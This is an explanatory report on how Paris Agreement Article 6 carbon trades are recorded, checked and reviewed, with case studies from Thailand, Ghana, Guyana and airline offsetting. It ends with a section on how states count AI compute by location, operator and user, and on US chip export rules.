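When countries trade in units other than tonnes, their reports may also differ because they convert those units differently. Suppose A sold B 200,000 megawatt-hours of renewable electricity. A might count 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and report 100,000 tonnes, while B counted 0.6 and reported 120,000. The totals would differ even though every identifier matched. In Sharm el-Sheikh, the Parties had asked their technical advisers to examine how conversion affects the annual tables, aiming to ensure that a buyer does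 not acquire more in the original unit than the seller transferred.

When the check finds the gap, the secretariat notifies A and B and publicly marks the information as inconsistent. The Parties request, but do not require, that countries not use inconsistent ITMOs until they have resolved the inconsistency. If B has already reported them as used, it can follow the request by removing that entry from its next submission. B can do this without penalty because entries for earlier years do not become final until the end of the NDC period.

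### What the expert review adds

In an Article 6 technical expert review, a team of at least two experts examines the documents behind the figures. Their combined skills must fit the information under review. They work from the countries' submissions and do not inspect the kilns. Here they could read A's authorization. If it covers only 100,000 tonnes from 2025, B's claim to 120,000 looks doubtful. If it covers a million, A may have left out a transfer. The experts can ask both governments for an explanation and recommend a correction in their report.

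This review is slower than an automated comparison, but it can find errors that the comparison misses. If both governments had relied on the same wrong contract and reported 120,000, their tables would agree and the software would accept them. Reviewers might notice that the initial report described a project too small to save that much, but they might also miss it, since the quality of the project is outside their remit.

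A government that ignores the reviewers faces growing publicity. Under rules adopted at Sharm el-Sheikh, the secretariat must list each country's persistent inconsistencies and failures to respond in an annual summary of the reviews, and publish them on the platform. In Baku, the Parties adopted stricter rules for significant or persistent inconsistencies that affect an emissions balance. Each country involved "shall" address the inconsistency to avoid double counting, and the secretariat must explicitly notify the Parties' annual conference.

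The Parties also invited the Paris Agreement's compliance committee to consult the lead reviewers when it takes up such a case. The committee cannot impose penalties, and it needs the country's consent to start a discussion about this kind of inconsistency. If B kept insisting on its 120,000 tonnes, every other government could see that it had broken a rule, but B would still have its 20,000 tonnes because no one has the power to remove them from its balance.

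Publicity may be enough to deter a government that wants to keep trading. A's other customers will ask why its tables do not match, and companies in B may not want credits that have been publicly flagged. Publicity is probably a weaker deterrent at the end of an NDC period, when a country just short of its target has the most to gain from a doubtful claim and can worry about its reputation later.

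### Checking before or after

Kyoto's log would have rejected the sale of the 20,000 tonnes before B entered them in its own account, because units numbered 100001 to 120000 would not have been in A's account.

Under Article 6, B may learn of the missing tonnes after April 2027, a year or more after the sale. At 20 dollars a tonne, it has paid 400,000 dollars for them. The seller may have spent the money or gone out of business, and B may have kept a power station open because it was counting on those tonnes. If B has resold some of them, a third country has the same problem. If the tonnes are checked before the sale, nobody has to reverse these transactions.

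One argument for checking trades afterwards is that they vary so much. Under Kyoto, a few dozen governments traded through registries that were all connected to one log. Nearly two hundred Parties may trade under Article 6. Some measure in tonnes and others in megawatt-hours, and a small country may keep its register in a spreadsheet. If every trade required a live connection to a central computer, many of the countries that Article 6 is meant to help would be excluded from the start.

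Countries also had a political reason not to let the log block transfers. That power would give the secretariat, or whoever writes the software's rules, a veto over agreements between governments. The log could also block valid transfers by mistake. The 20,000 tonnes might be a legitimate sale that A's officials forgot to enter, and correcting the record later would do less harm than cancelling the contract.

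These arguments explain why the Parties did not rebuild Kyoto's log for every trade, but they are a less convincing reason to count a use that has no matching transfer report. The secretariat could accept B's table unchanged and still leave the 20,000 tonnes out of B's adjustment until A reported the transfer. Countries could still trade without prior approval.

But under that design, if A never submitted its table, B would lose tonnes it had honestly bought. This could not happen in the same way under Kyoto, because A's registry had to take part for the sale to go through. How serious the problem is depends on how reliably host countries report, and their early record is poor.

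### How far the system had come by 2026

By 15 November 2025, governments had submitted information on 39 cooperative approaches, according to the UNFCCC's report on the Belém conference, which contains decision 19/CMA.7. Fourteen Parties had provided 24 authorizations, and 16 Parties had filed initial reports. Only four had submitted annual information, and one the regular information that belongs in the annex to its transparency report.

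The software can compare two countries' accounts only if both have submitted tables. Four Parties make at most six pairs, and a pair is useful only if the two have traded with each other, so for most arrangements the software had nothing to compare. Some of this was to be expected, since a country can authorize a project years before the project delivers any tonnes. But because the automated check could have found only a few mismatches so far, its results are little evidence of how accurate the accounts are.

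Expert review was further along, with the first round complete by the Belém conference. Reviewers had found inconsistencies with the guidance. The Parties urged the countries concerned to deal with them, while acknowledging that reporting was at an early stage. They asked reviewers to explain their findings and recommendations clearly, and told the secretariat to offer training on the points where countries had gone wrong. They also planned an informal discussion of recurring problems for November 2026, which was to be "facilitative, non-punitive, non-prescriptive".

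The international registry was due by 2024 and the first full version of the database and platform by June 2025, but the infrastructure was behind schedule. In Belém the Parties noted "with concern" the status of the recording and tracking systems as of 31 October 2025 and asked the secretariat to implement them "expeditiously". At the start of 2026, the UN registry still had unfinished work and a procedure that might need revision. Countries that wanted to trade in the meantime had to use their own registries, someone else's or stopgaps.

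Lack of money was part of the trouble. The Parties put the shortfall for work on Article 6.2 in 2024 and 2025 at 8 million dollars, and estimated that the secretariat would need 14.1 million for 2026 and 2027. They urged governments to contribute voluntarily, which is an awkward way to fund a ledger that has to work every year until at least the 2030s. The Parties recognised this and put the "sufficiency and stability" of funding on the agenda for June 2026, aiming for a decision in Antalya that November.

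The outcome of that plan is uncertain. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference failed to agree on its overall pact but adopted many separate items. *COP31 After the Breakdown* (2026), a post on the personal blog Erkan's Field Diary, lists Article 6 among the subjects of the adopted decisions, but does not separate trading under Article 6.2 from the UN-run mechanism or from Article 6.8, which covers cooperation without markets. Article 6.8 was still unresolved halfway through the conference, according to Kung's *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (2026). The blog post is therefore weak evidence for a new Article 6.2 decision, and it gives no reason to think that the funding problem is solved.

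The next biennial transparency reports are due on 31 December 2026. A draft of the failed pact, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), counts 140 first reports submitted as of 17 November, almost two years after they were due. Countries that trade under Article 6 must include their adjustments in the new reports, and the figures must match those in their latest annual tables. If a host country is late with either document, the buyer has no official figure to check its own against.

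## Transfers in practice, 2022 to 2026: governments, airlines and companies

By June 2026, countries had listed 27,740,821 ITMOs in their annual tables, according to UNFCCC's *Article 6 Markets Day* (2026), slides from an event in Bonn. That is about a twentieth of what Thailand expected to emit in 2030 without climate policies. In the slides, 7.6 million are dated 2021, 9.6 million 2022, 10.1 million 2023 and only 0.4 million 2024. These are presumably the years of the emissions cuts, because no country transferred an ITMO for use towards an NDC before December 2023. The 2024 figure is probably low because cuts take time to verify and report.

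Climate Focus' *Carbon Markets 2026 H1* (2026) gives almost the same total, 28 million, and describes the units as transferred between countries, but many of them probably went to airlines. The largest known supplier is Guyana, which sells credits for keeping its forests standing. Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise?* (2026) cites an estimate that 84 per cent of Guyana's credits for 2016 to 2020, or 28.2 million, were surplus. That implies a total of about 33.6 million, or 6.7 million a year. If Guyana kept up that pace from 2021 to 2023, it supplied about 20 million of the 27.7 million.

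Neither source gives a total for ITMOs that countries have used towards their NDCs. UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025) reports 14 authorizations on the UN platform as of 31 October 2025, while the Parties counted 24 in their Belém decision that November. There are far more agreements between governments. Climate Focus counted 112 by the end of June 2026, up from the 99 in IGES's *The Paris Agreement Article 6 Implementation Status Report* (2025), and Japan, Singapore and Switzerland are the buyers in about three quarters of them. But an agreement may be only a memorandum in which two ministries say they would like to cooperate. According to allAfrica's *Is Article 6 Delivering Climate Finance?* (2026), an official of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development said at COP31 that agreements alone do not generate finance.

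### Bangkok's electric buses

Thailand and Switzerland completed the first transfer for use towards an NDC. The seller, Energy Absolute, runs electric buses on private routes in Bangkok. The buyer, the KliK Foundation, represents Swiss fuel importers, and Swiss law requires it to offset some of their emissions. ThePrint reported that an Energy Absolute executive told Reuters the price was above 30 dollars per credit.

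Thailand and Switzerland signed their agreement on 24 June 2022, and the companies signed the purchase contract the same day. Thailand then authorized up to 500,000 tonnes from the buses. In its letter of authorization, the Government of Thailand (2025) defines "first transfer" as the first international transfer from the Thai registry to the Swiss one.

The Government of Thailand's *Updated initial report* (2025) describes a method called "cancellation-to-recreation", which is used instead of passing units directly between the Thai and Swiss registries. The Thai registry moves the credits into a special cancellation account and sends their serial numbers to the Swiss registry, which creates matching ITMOs. If the Swiss registry created a block twice, the Thai registry would still look correct, so the Thai registrar has to check with its Swiss counterpart that the actions of the two registries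 match.

The first 1,916 ITMOs reached KliK's account on 15 December 2023, according to ESG News' *Bangkok E-Bus Programme spearheads climate action with historic ITMOs issuance*. Reports such as S&P Global's *Switzerland, Thailand conclude first Article 6.2 deal* (2024) made the news widely known in January 2024. The governments approved the next batch on 2 April 2026, according to The Nation's *New ITMO issuances for NDC use* (2026). It contained 49,717 ITMOs for cuts made in 2023 and 2024. A third issuance, for 2025, has followed.

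The buses have delivered much less than planned:

| Period of the cuts | Expected (tonnes) | Transferred (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 10,383 | 1,916 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 142,123 | 49,717 |
| Together | 152,506 | 51,633 |

At the pace of 2023 and 2024, Thailand will have transferred about 200,000 tonnes by 2030. It has chosen averaging, so it would add 20,000 tonnes to its 2030 emissions. If Switzerland uses a yearly path, it will subtract the full 200,000 over the decade. The difference hardly matters next to Thailand's target of about 388 million tonnes, but it would matter if Thailand transferred a thousand times as much and still used averaging.

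According to KliK Foundation's *New ITMO issuances for NDC use from Bangkok E-Bus Programme*, Switzerland cancels 2 per cent of the foundation's ITMOs, about 1,000 of the second batch, to benefit the climate.

### Ghana's cookstoves

In July 2025 Switzerland completed a purchase of credits from a cookstove project in Ghana, which Swissinfo puts at 11,733 ITMOs. Together with the first Thai batch, that was 0.04 per cent of what the Swiss government planned to buy by 2030. A Swiss official expected another 60,000 by the end of 2025, but the next Thai batch did not arrive until April 2026. Including that batch, the Swiss total is below 0.2 per cent of the plan.

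Public information about this sale is limited. Carbon Market Watch found in April 2026, nine months after the transfer, that information about the project was available only on a Swiss website, not on the UN platform. Climate Action Tracker (2026) notes that Switzerland publishes project documents online but redacts some of them.

Have the two sides of each deal reported matching entries? UNFCCC's *Reports*, the public list of what countries have submitted, shows when each annual table arrived. As of 9 October 2026, the position was as follows:

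| | Thailand, first batch | Thailand, second batch | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITMOs | 1,916 | 49,717 | 11,733 |
| Transfer | December 2023 | April 2026 | July 2025 |
| Earliest host table that could show it | April 2025 | Due April 2027 | June 2026 |
| Earliest Swiss table that could show it | April 2026 | Due April 2027 | April 2026 |
| Result of a comparison | None listed | Not yet possible | None listed |

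Switzerland is the buyer in every case, and the list contains no Swiss table before 23 April 2026, so for more than two years after the first transfer the secretariat had no Swiss figure to compare with Thailand's. It now has both, but the list does not show whether they agree. According to UNFCCC, by October 2025 the secretariat had finished a tool that checks whether a table is properly filled in, but was only starting on the part that compares countries' entries for mismatches.

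The list also shows no updated initial report from Ghana or Switzerland since 2023, although both had started a new arrangement. They may not have broken any rule, because a country can wait until its next biennial transparency report if it considers that practical. That report is due on 31 December 2026, so the first official description of the cookstove deal could come 17 months after the credits were transferred.

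### What the expert reviewers found

By October 2026 reviewers had finished 16 reviews of reports from 15 Parties, and they found inconsistencies in every review. The UN list labels the findings of five reviews "inconsistencies" and those of the other eleven "significant inconsistencies". The eleven are not necessarily worse, because reviewers examined the first five reports in October 2024, a month before the Parties adopted the Baku rules on significant inconsistencies, and applied the new rules to the later reports.

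An "inconsistency" here usually means that a report does not meet the guidance. It doesn't mean that two countries have counted the same tonne. In the first round all the countries had written something under every heading, and the reviewers' usual complaint was that the information was not transparent or complete enough. The secretariat's summary of that round names the topics that caused the most trouble:

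- how a country authorizes ITMOs, and how the trade helps it meet its NDC;
- how it will apply its adjustments over the NDC period;
- how it ensures that trading does not raise global emissions, and that baselines are cautious;
- how it avoids harm to people and the environment, and respects human rights.

The item on adjustments relates most directly to double counting. Reviewers found that two of the five countries needed help with adjustments, and three needed help keeping their reports consistent with their partners'.

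The UN list shows none of these inconsistencies as resolved. Countries can correct them in their next updated report or in their regular information, and some have tried. Thailand submitted an update in October 2025, which reviewers have not yet assessed. Japan also submitted one, and reviewers again found significant inconsistencies. Suriname's report was part of the first round in 2024, and its review is still pending. Carbon Market Watch suspects the delay is related to Suriname's plan to sell forest results from a separate UN scheme that was not set up as a market.

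Thailand's update shows that a complete answer may still be weak. The government says its trade with Switzerland cannot raise global emissions because Thailand will adjust for every ITMO, the cuts are real and verified, and both countries will use them within the same NDC period. This explanation omits averaging, which Schneider and Siemons found can raise emissions even when every cut is real, if a host's sales grow.

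Carbon Market Watch objects mainly to the limits on what reviewers may say. The Swiss environment office hired a ratings agency, BeZero Carbon, to assess two of the projects that Switzerland buys from. BeZero saw a moderately high risk that the bus programme's emission cuts would have happened anyway. It found a very high risk in the carbon accounting of a rice-growing project in Ghana, which suggests that the project overstates its savings. UN reviewers of the same two arrangements could write only that Switzerland's information was incomplete. A rating estimates risk and doesn't prove that a credit is worthless, but a buyer would learn more from it than from the UN review.

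Vanuatu's case is more clear-cut. The Article 6 guidance requires a baseline below business as usual. Vanuatu told reviewers that its solar project used an old Clean Development Mechanism method, which does not require one, and that the project would replace the method at the end of 2025. The reviewers could only recommend that Vanuatu change methods as soon as possible.

The UNFCCC's *Article 6 Technical Expert Review* describes the review as "facilitative, nonintrusive, and non-punitive". At the Belém conference, some governments blamed the poor results on inexperience. Others saw a structural failure and proposed a work programme to improve the review, but the final text did not include it. The first group has a point, since nearly all of these were first reports. But if every report fails, a buyer can't use the results to decide which host to avoid, because a country that wrote a vague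 paragraph about human rights has the same status as one with an inflated baseline. By June 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026), negotiators were asking how the reviews could better isolate the major concerns.

### Selling cuts that the host needs

A host can report perfectly and still make a bad deal by overselling. It sells its cheapest emission cuts, adjusts for them as promised, and then can meet its own target only with expensive ones.

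Suppose a host has to cut 10 million tonnes to meet its target. It can cut 6 million by repairing leaky gas pipes for 5 dollars a tonne and 4 million with wind farms for 15 dollars a tonne. Further cuts cost 60 dollars a tonne. Without trade, it would spend 30 million dollars on pipes and 60 million on wind, or 90 million in total.

Now a foreign buyer offers 20 dollars a tonne for the cuts from the pipes. The company that repairs the pipes spends 30 million dollars and earns 120 million, so it makes a profit. The host country adds 6 million tonnes to its emissions balance and has to replace the cuts it sold at 60 dollars a tonne, which costs 360 million. The country as a whole, including the company, spends 450 million and receives 120 million, so its net cost rises from 90 million to 330 million.

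The sale would have broken even only at 60 dollars a tonne, the cost of the cut that replaces the one sold. The cost of repairing the pipes doesn't affect that price. A government can easily overlook the replacement cost, because the company earns its profit now and the government doesn't have to find the 360 million dollars until years later. It may then decide not to spend the money and miss its target, and the buyer will still have subtracted the 6 million tonnes.

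Host countries have tried several remedies. Thailand authorizes only projects that go beyond its national action plan for the NDC, to avoid selling emission cuts it is already counting on. But if the planned measures deliver less than expected, Thailand will also need the cuts it has authorized for sale.

Thailand has also capped the quantity it can sell at 500,000 tonnes. It expected the buses to save 612,861 tonnes by 2030, which would have left 112,861 tonnes, or 18 per cent, for its own target. But the buses are saving about a third of what it expected, so the total will probably stay below the cap, and Thailand could end up selling everything. If it had instead reserved 18 per cent of each batch, it would keep about 37,000 tonnes out of 200,000.

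Other hosts keep part of the cuts. The first credits issued under the Article 6.4 mechanism came from a project in Myanmar. Only the credits authorized for use in South Korea can go there, and Myanmar counts the rest towards its own NDC (Dodds, 2026, *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement*). Tunisia sold part of the cuts from two renewable energy projects through Japan's crediting scheme and kept the rest. In the gas pipe example, a host that kept half of the 6 million tonnes would reduce its loss from 240 million dollars to 120 million.

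Governments can also charge developers a fee for the adjustment, as Ghana does. In the example, a fee of 5 dollars a tonne would raise 30 million dollars, a twelfth of what the replacement cuts cost. A fee can cover the full amount only if the government knows roughly how much the next cut would cost and sets the money aside for it.

### When a government changes its mind

A host country that fears it has sold too many credits may want to revoke its authorization. Zimbabwe alarmed investors in May 2023, when its government declared existing carbon credit agreements void and claimed half of the revenue from future sales. It softened the terms within months. These were voluntary projects, and Zimbabwe was not withdrawing an Article 6 authorization, but the case shows the risk to developers and their investors, who had already spent money on the projects and stood to lose income from credits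 they had not yet sold.

The Baku rule would not have helped them much, because it normally protects only tonnes that the host has already transferred. If Thailand withdrew its authorization for the buses tomorrow, Switzerland would keep the 51,633 tonnes from the first two batches, and Thailand would still have to adjust for them. Thailand would keep the remaining tonnes under the cap, which are about 450,000 minus the 2025 batch.

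The contract determines who would bear that loss. If KliK pays on delivery, Energy Absolute would be left with more than 2,000 electric buses and no carbon revenue to help pay for them. KliK would still need to find other credits to comply with Swiss law, perhaps at a higher price. If KliK has paid in advance, it would also have to try to recover its money.

A host can also change the terms without withdrawing anything. In its letter, Thailand reserves the right to change its accounting method, but promises to apply whichever method it chooses to the whole NDC period. Switching from averaging to a yearly path would increase Thailand's total adjustments. Switzerland would lose nothing, because its subtraction does not depend on Thailand's method.

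### Airlines

The buyers in these cases are ultimately governments, which can check their accounts against the host country's. An airline has no emissions balance to check, so it depends entirely on the host's entry.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's offsetting scheme is called CORSIA. It covers international flights between participating countries, and its baseline is 85 per cent of the emissions from such flights in 2019. Until 2032, every airline has to offset the same fraction of its emissions:

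(all airlines' emissions in the year − baseline) ÷ all airlines' emissions in the year.

If these flights emitted 400 million tonnes in 2019, the baseline is 340 million. If they emit 425 million in a later year, the fraction is 85 ÷ 425, or 20 per cent. An airline that emits 5 million tonnes then has to buy and cancel a million credits, even if its own emissions have not grown.

CORSIA accepts credits for emissions cuts made since 2021 only if the host country has authorized them and promised to make a corresponding adjustment, so that it can't also claim the same cuts.

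An airline has to act on that promise before it can check whether the host has kept it. For flights from 2024 to 2026, airlines must cancel their credits by 31 January 2028. The host's biennial transparency report covering its adjustments for 2025 and 2026 is due eleven months later, and may be late. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 observers alarmed as missing BTRs delay corresponding adjustment* (2026) reports that dozens of governments were still late with their first reports in June 2026, a year and a half after the deadline.

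CORSIA's rules deal with this by requiring the crediting programmes, which issue the credits, to have a procedure for compensating for or replacing any credits that a host claims as well. There are three main ways to do it:

- The project's developer guarantees to replace the credits. This costs little at the start, but many developers are small companies with a single project, and such a company may have no money left when the claim comes.
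- An insurer covers the risk. MIGA, the World Bank's insurer against political risk, offers protection against governments that go back on a letter of authorization.
- The programme itself replaces the credits, for example from a reserve.

Insurance against a missing adjustment corrects the double claim only if it replaces the credits. Suppose a host fails to adjust for a million credits that an airline has used. If the insurer buys and cancels a million credits from another host that has adjusted, there is again one cut for each tonne the airline emitted. If the insurer instead pays the airline 20 million dollars, the airline has its money back, but the double claim remains.

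Credits are also hardest to replace when replacements are most needed. When a government refuses to adjust, every credit from its country needs replacing at once, whereas a fire affects only one project. If 10 million credits suddenly need replacing, the price may double, and an insurer that promised to refund the original price will cover only half the cost. An insurer must also decide when a late adjustment counts as a missing one, because a policy that expires in 2029 would be of little use if the host country's report arrived in 2030.

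### Guyana's forests

Guyana's credits are the main example of this trade. According to Climate Focus, they made up nearly a third of all nature-based credits buyers used up in the first half of 2026, largely because of demand from airlines. Guyana has also reported more than most hosts. It has filed annual tables for several years, and in March 2026 it submitted regular information on its NDC period, which ended in 2025. Reviewers had not finished assessing that submission by October.

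The doubts concern the forests. A programme normally credits a country for cutting deforestation below its past average, so a country that has always cleared very little can earn almost nothing. TREES, the standard Guyana uses, therefore lets countries with much forest and little deforestation set their baseline above that average. Its supporters can reasonably argue that such countries also need an incentive, because pressure from mining or farming may grow and nobody pays them for the trees they have kept.

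But a higher baseline can produce credits while emissions rise. Suppose a country has emitted 10 million tonnes a year from clearing forest, and the standard raises its baseline to 17 million. If its emissions rise to 11 million, it still receives 6 million credits. Those credits represent real cuts only if emissions would otherwise have risen to 17 million, which nobody can observe.

The UN reviewers found Guyana's report inconsistent with 16 requirements and said that its upward adjustments "do not constitute a conservative baseline". The estimate that 84 per cent of Guyana's credits were surplus covers 2016 to 2020, before Article 6 trading began, so those credits cannot be ITMOs. The estimate is still relevant because Guyana continued to use the same approach.

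Carbon Market Watch also criticizes the reserve of credits that covers forests later burned or logged. The standard sets the contribution to this reserve at 25 per cent of a country's credits and reduces it for countries that show their risk is low. Guyana claimed every available reduction and contributes 5 per cent.

None of the protections that airlines buy against a missing adjustment would help if the credits themselves are weak. If Guyana adds the promised 6 million tonnes to its emissions balance, the insurer owes nothing, even if the forest would have stood anyway. Only a demanding target would force the host country to replace weak credits with real cuts.

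### Does a company's claim need an adjustment?

Airlines have to follow CORSIA's rules, but most companies that buy credits do so voluntarily, to call a product or a business "carbon neutral". The Glasgow rules let the host country authorize this use and adjust for it, but no rule under the Paris Agreement requires companies to buy authorized credits. Environmental groups, crediting programmes and buyers have argued for years about whether companies should have to.

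For example, a company might emit 100,000 tonnes and buy 100,000 credits from a country with a target of 900,000 tonnes. Without the purchase, the country would just have met its target.

| Tonnes | Host emits | Company emits | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Purchase, no adjustment, host relaxes another policy | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Purchase, no adjustment, host keeps its other policies | 800,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
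| Purchase with adjustment | 800,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |

Those who want an adjustment point to the second row. The company has told its customers that a cut elsewhere balances its emissions, but total emissions are what they would have been without the purchase. The company paid for a cut that the host had already promised, so the host didn't have to make it some other way. Customers who pay extra for a neutral product get no reduction in emissions for their money. Supporters of an adjustment add that an airline making the same purchase would need one, and that the effect on the atmosphere is the same whether or not the buyer was under a legal obligation.

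Their opponents reply that companies and countries keep separate accounts. When a steelmaker cuts its own emissions, both it and its country report the cut, and nobody calls that double counting, because no one adds the two accounts together. Under the Paris Agreement, governments compare only national accounts, which a company's claim does not change. No country subtracts the company's credits from its emissions, so no second country can use them to emit more than its target allows.

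They also think the third row is more realistic than the second. Many poorer countries are not on course to meet their targets, or have made part of them conditional on foreign money. A company that pays for clean stoves in such a country is helping to fill a shortfall, and the government has no spare policy it could relax in response. Requiring an adjustment would also stop most of this funding for now. In 2025, IGES counted about 11,000 projects in the pipelines of the independent crediting standards, but only eight letters of authorization. A government that fears overselling has good reason not to issue many more.

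The comparison with the steelmaker works for a company reporting its own emissions, but not for one claiming an offset. The steelmaker uses its cut once, to show that its own emissions are lower. The company in the example uses the host country's cut to cancel emissions that still occur, usually in another country. That claim is true only if total emissions are lower than they would otherwise have been, which depends on whether the host uses the credited cut to allow more emissions elsewhere. A corresponding adjustment takes that choice away from the host, provided the host's target is tight. Without an adjustment, the company's claim depends on the host government's future climate policy.

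The argument about money is stronger, but it shows only that a company can truthfully say it helped Ghana or Myanmar reach a target, not that its own emissions are cancelled. The Parties' term for unauthorized Article 6.4 credits, "mitigation contribution", fits that claim. However, companies sell fewer products by saying "we contributed" than by saying "carbon neutral".

The main voluntary standard-setters have sided with the separate-ledgers view in not requiring corresponding adjustments. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market sets quality criteria for credits. Its 2023 framework does not require authorization, but lets programmes mark the credits that have it. The council's quality label, which a fifth of the credits issued in the first half of 2026 carried, therefore does not by itself show whether the host will adjust. The Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative,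 which covers what companies may say about credits, does not require an adjustment in its 2023 code either, but asks companies to disclose whether there is one. The Science Based Targets initiative approves companies' climate targets, and its 2021 net-zero standard does not let companies count any purchased credits towards their emission-cutting targets.

In 2024 the European Union adopted a consumer law with a stricter rule on advertising. From 27 September 2026, the law bans claims that a product has a neutral or reduced climate impact because of offsets, even if the host country has made an adjustment.

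## How states began to count AI compute by location and by user, 2022 to 2026

Each Party to the Paris Agreement estimates the emissions released on its own territory, which gave the Parties a common starting point. Governments have no such agreed starting point for AI compute. Since 2022 they have begun to count, license and cap the chips that train and run AI systems, sometimes by the chips' location and sometimes by the nationality of a company involved.

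### What the totals are for

States count compute partly for planning. *The geography of AI compute*, a summary of OECD work, lists several reasons why the location of chips matters even though anyone can rent them over the internet. Nearby chips shorten delays in real-time applications, data centers attract jobs and investment, and a government can enforce its rules more easily within its own borders. A ministry can also use a national count to see what its universities and companies lack at home.

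Export control is another reason to count compute. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to keep China and some other countries from building the most capable AI systems, so it needs to know how much compute companies from those countries can use, including compute located abroad.

Some researchers also want states to agree on limits to AI development. Such an agreement needs something that outsiders can check, and large clusters of chips are easier to observe than code or data.

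These purposes require different counts. An official planning power lines needs to know which chips will draw electricity in the country, regardless of who rents them. An official worried about a rival's military AI needs to know how much compute the rival's companies can use, including chips in other countries.

### Four states with a claim to one cluster

Suppose 10,000 chips stand in a data center in Malaysia. A Japanese company owns them, a US cloud company runs the data center, and the customer renting all of them is a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. At least four states could put the cluster in their national totals:

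| State | Test | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Where the chips stand | Malaysia |
| Owner state | Where the owner of the chips has its headquarters | Japan |
| Operator state | Where the company running the data center or cloud service has its headquarters | United States |
| User state | Where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters | Singapore or China |

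If Malaysia, Japan, the United States and China each count the cluster, their totals contain 40,000 chips, although only 10,000 exist.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two principles of international law that support these claims. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens within its borders, which supports Malaysia's claim. Under the nationality principle, a state also has jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. The United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. But a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the government can enforce its orders.

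The user state is the hardest to identify because it can be defined by the customer's own address, which would assign the 10,000 chips to Singapore, or by the customer's ultimate parent, which would assign them to China. A company could change the address that counts by setting up a subsidiary in another country, so a government that wants to prevent evasion will prefer to count by ultimate parent. It must then trace ownership through holding companies, some of them in countries that do not publish ownership records.

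### Counting cloud regions

The first public tallies of AI compute were by location. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins published what they call the first attempt to map the chips that anyone can rent from a public cloud. They used the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers, three American and three Chinese, to list every "cloud region", a group of connected data centers usually named after a nearby city. Then they recorded which of five types of Nvidia chip each region offered as of October 2023.

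The study found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27, the United States 22, and the rest of the world 52. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training AI. Which country leads therefore depends on whether the count includes all 101 regions or only those with the best chips.

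The list of countries also depends on how Hong Kong is classified. Lehdonvirta and colleagues treat it separately because its legal system is partly its own and the providers list it separately. US export rules treat it as part of China, and counting it that way would raise China's total from 27 to 30.

The map's main weakness is that it counts regions, so one with a few hundred chips weighs as much as one with 50,000. The providers treat chip quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts interviewed for the study could or would give a number. They agreed that US regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so counting chips would probably widen the US lead. The map also leaves out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters that companies such as Meta build for themselves.

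The OECD developed this method with the same research group and has since automated it. Its software queries the interfaces of seven providers and records which chips each "availability zone", a subdivision of a region, offers. It then assigns the zone to a tier based on the best chip available there. A single Nvidia A100, launched in 2020, puts a zone in the same top tier as a hall full of the newest B300s. The OECD acknowledges that this shows availability but not scale, and plans to add estimates of energy use and data center capacity.

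Both tallies would assign the cluster in the example to Malaysia, if they included it at all, and neither would show that a foreign customer had rented every chip. A country could therefore rank well while its own researchers waited for access, or rank near the bottom while its companies rented all the compute they needed abroad. The OECD warns against reading the results as a measure of success because some governments deliberately secure compute through partnerships with other countries.

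### How far the US total moves

Counting compute by company gives considerably different results. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), a later work by the Oxford researchers, considers the nationality of the provider and the chip vendor as well as the territory. Richardson and colleagues built a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States that records the host country and, where they could find it, the operator's nationality. They searched for projects in 193 countries, found some in 123, and stopped collecting in the third quarter of 2024. The projects, some of which were only planned, represent about $360 billion of investment.

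US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the US share of investment was 56 per cent. Operators from the host country accounted for 11 per cent of all investment and Chinese companies for 5 per cent, although Chinese projects are probably under-reported. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36 per cent.

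These figures allow a rough calculation for the United States. Richardson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's compute capacity stands on US soil. If US companies also operate 48 per cent of the other 46 per cent, the US share by operator is

54 + 0.48 × 46 ≈ 76 per cent.

If every project without an identified operator also turned out to be American, the share would be

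54 + 0.84 × 46 ≈ 93 per cent.

| Way of counting | United States | All other countries |
|---|---|---|
| By host state | 54% | 46% |
| By operator state, identified operators only | 76% | 24% |
| By operator state, if all unidentified operators are American | 93% | 7% |
| By user state | Unknown | Unknown |

The calculation combines an estimate of existing capacity with the value of investments, some of them only planned, so it shows only roughly how large the shift is. The US total also still includes any compute that foreign companies operate in the United States, which the dataset does not cover. Even so, changing the definition adds at least a fifth of the world's compute to the US total.

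Counting data centers by operator state instead of host state can remove nearly all of a smaller host's total. If a government in Africa or Latin America attracts three large data centers, all run by American cloud companies, its count is three by host state but zero by operator state. Richardson and colleagues argue that building locally therefore does not guarantee the control that many governments hope for.

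The most serious gap, shown in the last row of the table, is that neither source records who rents the chips. The operators know because they bill the customers, but their billing records are private.

### US export rules, from destination to headquarters

US export rules for advanced chips were based at first on where the chips were going, and later also on which companies were involved. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, first required licences for advanced chips going to China, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Chinese companies could still buy the chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and press reports showed that some did. In October 2023 the bureau therefore extended the requirement to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered,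 in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going.

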